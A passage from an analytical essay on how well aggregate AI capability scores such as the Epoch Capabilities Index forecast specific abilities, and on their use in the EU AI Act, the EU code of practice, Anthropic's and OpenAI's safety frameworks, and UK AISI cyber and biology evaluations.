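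Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the same approach to their May 2026 table, which includes many reasoning models. Its median error was 5.9 points when it used the eight benchmarks with the most scores, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress, their method for filling in missing scores. They refitted the weights and hid scores at random, so the result shows that the approach can work on recent data, but not that the 2024 weights would have worked.

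Random splits hide the problem in other studies too. When Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability estimates forecast METR's time horizons, they chose the models for fitting at random, so models from both paradigms could appear in both the fitting and test sets. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis of WILD, partly because of the cost and partly because such models add settings such as reasoning effort, and the same model at low and high effort behaves like two models with different abilities.

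Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well BenchPress forecasts new models' scores when fitted on older models. They divided their 84 models into thirds by release date and fitted BenchPress on either the oldest or the middle third. They then gave it three scores from each model in the newest third and used it to forecast other scores for those models. Forecasts from the oldest third were worse than those from the middle third, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about twice in 1,000 experiments.

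The split falls close to the shift to reasoning training. By release date, the oldest third of the models ends just before Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and consists mostly of models without reasoning training. The newest third starts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). But the oldest models were also the weakest, and forecasts for much stronger models tend to fail even when training methods stay the same. A cleaner test would compare equally capable models with and without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, and o1-mini, which is, would be candidates, since Ho and colleagues estimate their capabilities at 2.09 and 2.16.

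In another test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos forecast scores for each of 27 models, using only data from earlier models and some of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points when they used one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. All 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, were released in the reasoning era, so most of the forecasts could draw on several earlier reasoning models.

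As in the test with five chosen benchmarks, the median error includes the revealed scores as forecasts with zero error, which lowers it most when ten are revealed. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so its median error of 0.5 points with ten revealed is roughly the smallest error among the 11 scores that were actually forecast.

DeepSeek-R1 is the closest case to a test of forecasting across the change in training methods, because o1 was the only large reasoning model among the 23 older models. With five of R1's scores revealed, the median error was 7.2 points, well above the typical 4.83. But the errors were similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (7.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7.0), even though their forecasts could draw on more reasoning models. The new training method may have made R1 harder to forecast, but it didn't make the forecasts useless once a few of R1's own scores were available.

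Two further results suggest that the method recovers as models of the new kind accumulate. Reasoning models, which outnumber the others in the table by 51 to 31, are now easier to forecast than the others, though they also tend to be stronger, which could explain some of the difference. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed the newest 17 models, nearly all from 2026, and forecast the rest of each one's scores from two-thirds of them and the older models. Two dimensions still gave the smallest errors on the log-odds scale. All 17 are reasoning models, as are many of the models used to forecast them, so this test can't show whether two dimensions would still work best after the next change in training methods.

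Maimon and colleagues' factors lost more accuracy on newer models. None of these tests involved a new type of task. If the broker had tried older models on declarations, a new model's benchmark scores would help the broker estimate its ability, but not determine whether declarations had become easier for models of its kind.

### Faster progress or a different mixture of skills

Aggregate scores began rising faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards, and advises caution about estimates from before 2023. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

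The April date is five months before o1-preview was released, although Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models. The gap may come from the fitting method, which requires the two trend lines to meet. Lines rising at 8 and 15 points a year from a common point in April are about 3 points apart by September. So if reasoning models brought a sudden gain of 3 points in September, followed by faster growth, the method would still date the change to April.

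Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and tested them on data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two independent straight lines fitted each of these measures best. Epoch AI also reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning training probably explains much of the difference, but once it worked, developers also had less reason to put their best work into models without it.

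An index can rise faster even when only some skills are improving faster. Suppose half of the benchmarks in an index reward checkable reasoning and half do not, and that scores on both halves once rose by 8 points a year. If the reasoning half speeds up to 22 points a year and the other half stays at 8, the average rises by 15, the same as if every skill had improved by 15. A forecaster who assumed equal progress would expect customs work to improve by 15 points a year when it might improve by only 8.

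The other measures don't show which of these happened. METR tests models on long software tasks, so the acceleration went beyond exam questions. But much software work, like mathematics, has checkable answers and so suits reinforcement learning, and few benchmarks cover work without such answers.

Epoch AI's separate indices for each field are of limited help here. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, they take the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' abilities. That makes their values comparable with the general ECI, but Epoch AI says they can't be used to assess long-term progress in different fields.

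Even the 90% figure depends on the choice of S-shaped curve. The essay *General capability* points out that this choice determines the distances between models, so another curve could make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

The choice of period also matters. Ho and colleagues described capabilities as rising in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. But based on the scores in their table, capabilities rose by about 0.17 units a year from GPT-4 (March 2023) to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), and by about 0.72 a year from then to GPT-5 (August 2025). Three hand-picked models can't establish a trend, but they show how the pace can change sharply within a longer period described by a straight line.

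The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. For example, a developer that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice before it uses the whole budget. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. The ECI had not clearly slowed by September 2026, but a forecast that extends the recent line still depends on this extra source of growth lasting or another replacing it.

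### What refitting does to old scores

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's ECI can shift when new data arrive even if its own results stay the same. In the example with Models P and R, once reasoning models dominate the data, the estimated difficulty of mathematics falls towards 0 and that of recall rises towards 2. An older model tested only on mathematics, with a score of 50%, would drop from an ability of 1 to nearly 0. One tested only on recall, with the same score, would rise from 1 to nearly 2.

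The two models would go from a tie to a gap of almost 2 units, although nobody had retested either one. Real shifts should be much smaller, because Epoch AI requires at least four informative scores per model. They will be largest for models that developers tested on an unusual mix of benchmarks.

The scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, don't prevent this. The first is a non-reasoning model and the second a reasoning model, so the fixed 20-point gap spans the change in paradigm. Suppose new data increase the underlying gap between them by 10% but don't change the gaps among older models. Rescaling to keep the gap at 20 points would shrink those older gaps by about 9%. Measured progress before 2024 would fall from 8 points a year to 7.3, and the later acceleration would look larger.

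Refitting usually improves the index as a summary of current data, but it can hide a failed forecast. Suppose an old curve predicts a score of 50% on a benchmark and new models score 73%. After refitting, the curve may pass close to 73%, and the chart will no longer show the error. To judge the original forecast, an analyst needs a dated copy of the abilities, difficulties and slopes used to make it.

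### Signs that a formula has expired

Epoch AI plots each benchmark's scores against the ECI with a fitted curve. If nearly all models trained with a new method fall on the same side of a curve fitted before they existed, the benchmark's estimated difficulty is probably wrong for them. Eight independent models would all fall on the same side by chance on about one benchmark in 128. An analyst who checks 100 benchmarks should expect roughly one false alarm, and more if the models are closely related. A shift across many benchmarks that share a feature, such as checkable answers, is better evidence than a shift on one.

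Comparing scores on successive editions of an exam can show whether gains from training extend to new questions of the same kind. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Two of them, II-Thought and FastCurl, improved on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 edition, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to existing benchmarks. A third, DeepScaleR, improved significantly across benchmarks. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so a gain of 10 percentage points is three more correct answers, and a model could fail to repeat it by chance. But if many new models did better on last year's exam than on an equally hard new one, the old exam would overstate their ability.

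An analyst can also check whether adding a third dimension to the formula or dropping the older models makes the forecasts much better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that two dimensions describe their current table but may not be enough for future models. If a refit moves many old models outside the ranges Epoch AI published for them, the new data probably conflict with the earlier difficulties and slopes.

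For customs work, the broker could look for the same signs with a small trial. Suppose a formula fitted to older models forecasts that a new model will complete 62% of declarations correctly, and it gets 80 out of 100 right. The gap is unlikely to be due to luck in the sample, but the model might be unusually good at customs forms. If models from two other developers, trained in the same new way, beat their forecasts by similar margins, the broker should re-estimate the task's difficulty using only the new models.

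## Judging dangerous abilities that have not been tested

The customs broker can run a trial before trusting a model with live shipments, and a poor choice costs some rejected declarations. AI developers and regulators have more at stake. A new model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and nobody can test every model thoroughly for every such ability. An aggregate capability score can affect which tests they run in two ways:

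- Rule-in: the score is high, so a dangerous ability may be present and someone should test for it.
- Rule-out: the score is modest, so the ability is absent and nobody needs to test for it.

A mistaken rule-in inference wastes the price of a test, whereas a mistaken rule-out inference can put a dangerous model into use without safeguards. If the test is reliable and finding the ability would prevent the harm, testing is worthwhile whenever

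chance that the ability is present > cost of the test ÷ harm from missing it

Suppose a test costs $100,000 and missing a dangerous ability would cause $100 million of harm. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.1%. If an aggregate score leaves a 2% chance, that is far too high to justify skipping the test.

A good track record doesn't easily provide the stronger evidence. If evaluators test 60 models that were rated harmless based on a score and find nothing dangerous, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 models without a miss, far more than all leading developers have released.

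### One forecast and twenty abilities

Suppose evaluators treat a 50% success rate on a test as the danger line, and a model's aggregate score forecasts 30%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the line is 20 ÷ 12, or 1.67, standard deviations above the forecast, and the model has about a 5% chance of exceeding it. That is nearly 50 times the probability at which testing becomes worthwhile, given the costs above. Skipping the test would be justified only if the forecast were below about 13%.

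Now suppose twenty dangerous abilities each have the same forecast, danger line and typical error. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the abilities exceeds its line is 0.952²⁰, or 38%. Someone who skipped all twenty tests because each ability was probably absent would therefore have a 62% chance of missing at least one that exceeds its line.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A new training method or a better harness could raise many abilities above their forecasts at once.

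| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one ability exceeds its line | Average number that do, in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

In every row, the expected number of dangerous abilities per model is about one. When the abilities are correlated, fewer models have any, but those that do have more of them on average. An evaluator who finds one unexpected ability should therefore look for others, even where the forecast risk was low.

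An error of 12 points may also be too low for tests that no model has taken. Park and colleagues found that when GPT-5 forecast scores from written descriptions of tests, it was off by about 15 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19. The chance of exceeding the line would then be 14% for one ability and more than 95% for at least one of twenty, if their errors were independent.

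Even a perfectly accurate forecast of a 30% success rate might not be reassuring, because attackers can often try again. If attempts are independent, the model has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. Attackers may also put more effort into elicitation than the people who ran the benchmarks did.

### General measures in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a general measure, training computation rather than a benchmark score, to decide which models need the most scrutiny. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Models with these capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, are classified as posing systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties to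 assess and reduce risks.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls training compute one of the relevant approximations for capability, and counts computing power for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It also requires thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, a demanding standard for any single number.

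Training compute above the threshold is evidence that a model belongs in the Act's systemic-risk class, but falling below it doesn't certify that a model is safe, because the European Commission can still place the model in that class. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII, include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But a small model trained intensively for hacking could stay outside the class until the Commission or its scientific panel noticed it.

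An aggregate score would reflect improvements in training that raw compute does not. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and nobody can change it by choosing different benchmarks. The Commission can add benchmarks to the criteria, so future rules could use both.

### Lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

Providers in the systemic-risk class can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must evaluate a model for all four even if its general score is low.

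A signatory has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. Three conditions apply:

1. The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
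3. The signatory knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards, and no other reason, that would materially increase the risk.

The signatory then doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to the model for monitoring after release. It must still run internal evaluations. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases large, medium and small models together. If the developer can show that the largest model is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones, it can do less work on those.

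The benchmark condition is stricter than a comparison of aggregate scores, because the new model must do no better than the reference model on each relevant benchmark. A model with a lower average but a much higher score on virus troubleshooting would not qualify for biological risk. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if nobody has put it through the code's full assessment, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

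Another, broader exemption means signatories don't have to protect a model against theft under the code if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense if the downloadable model is better at everything dangerous. If a signatory compared only general scores, the exemption could cover a model that was weaker overall but much better at cyber attacks.

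### What triggers a test at AI companies

Anthropic's early safety policy used general growth in capability to schedule tests for dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The 2024 version required tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements made after pre-training. Anthropic said that testing every three months had left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

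The first policy also required a safety buffer. Evaluations had to give warning before a model with six times the effective compute could reach a danger threshold. Anthropic (2026), a page recording the policy's history, includes a 2024 admission that evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. An Anthropic employee, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, conceded that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models but said the models were too far below the thresholds for this to matter much. A large margin can support the conclusion that a model is below a threshold even when the measurements are poor, but the margin shrinks as models improve.

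By February 2026 the margin had shrunk for the AI research and development threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That is a rule-in use of a capability comparison, because the comparison triggers closer scrutiny.

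Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, makes aggregate capability part of a threshold. Anthropic will treat AI research as dangerously automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration qualifies if aggregate capabilities advance, or are likely to advance, at least twice as fast as they otherwise would have, plausibly because of AI's contributions. An aggregate measure suits this purpose better than it suits forecasting one ability, because the danger here is the pace of general progress. But the measured pace depends on the scale, as it does for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

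OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, such as biology and chemistry. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had performed well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyber security. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work after this finding. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

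OpenAI treated the ability as present unless it was shown to be absent, and the evidence came from cyber tests. A general score could have prompted those tests but not replaced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI considers the framework, most of it written in 2023, no longer suited to its newest systems.

### Cyber ability above the general trend

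With Claude Mythos Preview, a dangerous ability, cyber capability, rose faster than a general score suggested. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in May 2026 that the model was near the existing trend on the ECI. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found it well above the trends in its cyber evaluations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 account for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since testing began.

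One developer's special training probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that AISI thought the gains extended beyond a single model family. Ordinary progress may also look like a sudden jump on long attacks, such as AISI's 32-step simulation, because small gains in accuracy per step compound over many steps.

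A forecast of Mythos Preview's cyber ability from its ECI would therefore have been too low. The score would still have been a good reason to test the model, since it was near the top of a rising trend. An error of the same size is riskier for models somewhat below the top, because it could leave a dangerous ability untested.

Even two kinds of cyber test can disagree about how far one model trails another. AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed ones:

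| Open-weight model | On narrow cyber tasks | On a 32-step simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

A closed model slightly weaker than DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow tasks might still be much better at long attacks. If its developer used results on narrow tasks to claim the EU code's exemption from protecting models against theft, a model with a dangerous ability could be left unprotected. AISI considers the results on long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

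AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", so the delay might differ for biology or persuasion. It also warned that the result could not predict whether future open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later test by AISI and its US counterpart supports the second warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in that test Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

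### Biology scores and laboratory work

Some dangerous knowledge closely follows general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) computed a general capability score from ordinary benchmarks and correlated it with scores on benchmarks meant to measure safety. More capable models had more hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Scores on several tests of ethics and truthfulness also tracked general capability, while scores on some tests of social bias did not. For these older models, a general score was a reasonable guide to what they knew about dangerous subjects, but not necessarily to whether they could help someone build a weapon.

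AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that later models outperformed experts with doctorates on harder biology tests, which involved answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It reported that models reached the expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by as much as 60%. Someone might have forecast from these scores that a beginner using such a model could do laboratory work that would otherwise require training.

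Hong and colleagues tested that idea in a randomised trial of models from mid-2025, published in February 2026. The models gave novices working in a biology laboratory no significant benefit. Written tests may overstate how much a model helps, because a beginner must also know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the steps by hand. The high scores were still a good reason to run the trial, because more written tests could not have settled whether the models would help novices in a laboratory.

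The trial is only limited evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability. A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with some benefit, and newer models may help more. The trial is also relevant to only one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, the one about helping people with basic technical backgrounds. Another threshold covers well-resourced teams that could use a model in place of a rare specialist to develop a new weapon. A model might help such a team a great deal even if it is of little use to novices.

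### Using an aggregate score as a first screen

An aggregate score is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. Developers already run the benchmarks, so calculating the score takes almost no extra work, and it may help evaluators notice a strong new model before anyone has thought of a specific danger. Thorough evaluations take much longer. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most methods and risks, and laboratory trials also need participants and equipment.

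Automated tests, once built, can be much cheaper than studies with human participants. One run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, there is little reason to skip the test because of an aggregate score. The score is more useful for deciding whether to go on to an expensive human study.

Before skipping such a study, evaluators should have a reference model that they have tested thoroughly for the same danger. The new model should score well below it on both the aggregate and relevant benchmarks, by a margin based on prediction errors for new types of task. The two models should have similar training and tools, and the evaluators should have tried hard to elicit the dangerous ability from the reference model. If a developer later gives the new model better tools or more training, evaluators must repeat the comparison.

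Evaluators should also test some of the models that pass the screen, chosen at random. If 20 models pass and one has a dangerous ability that the screen missed, thorough tests of five of them have a 25% chance of finding it. Such checks would soon reveal if the screen often misses dangerous abilities, but could take years to detect occasional misses.
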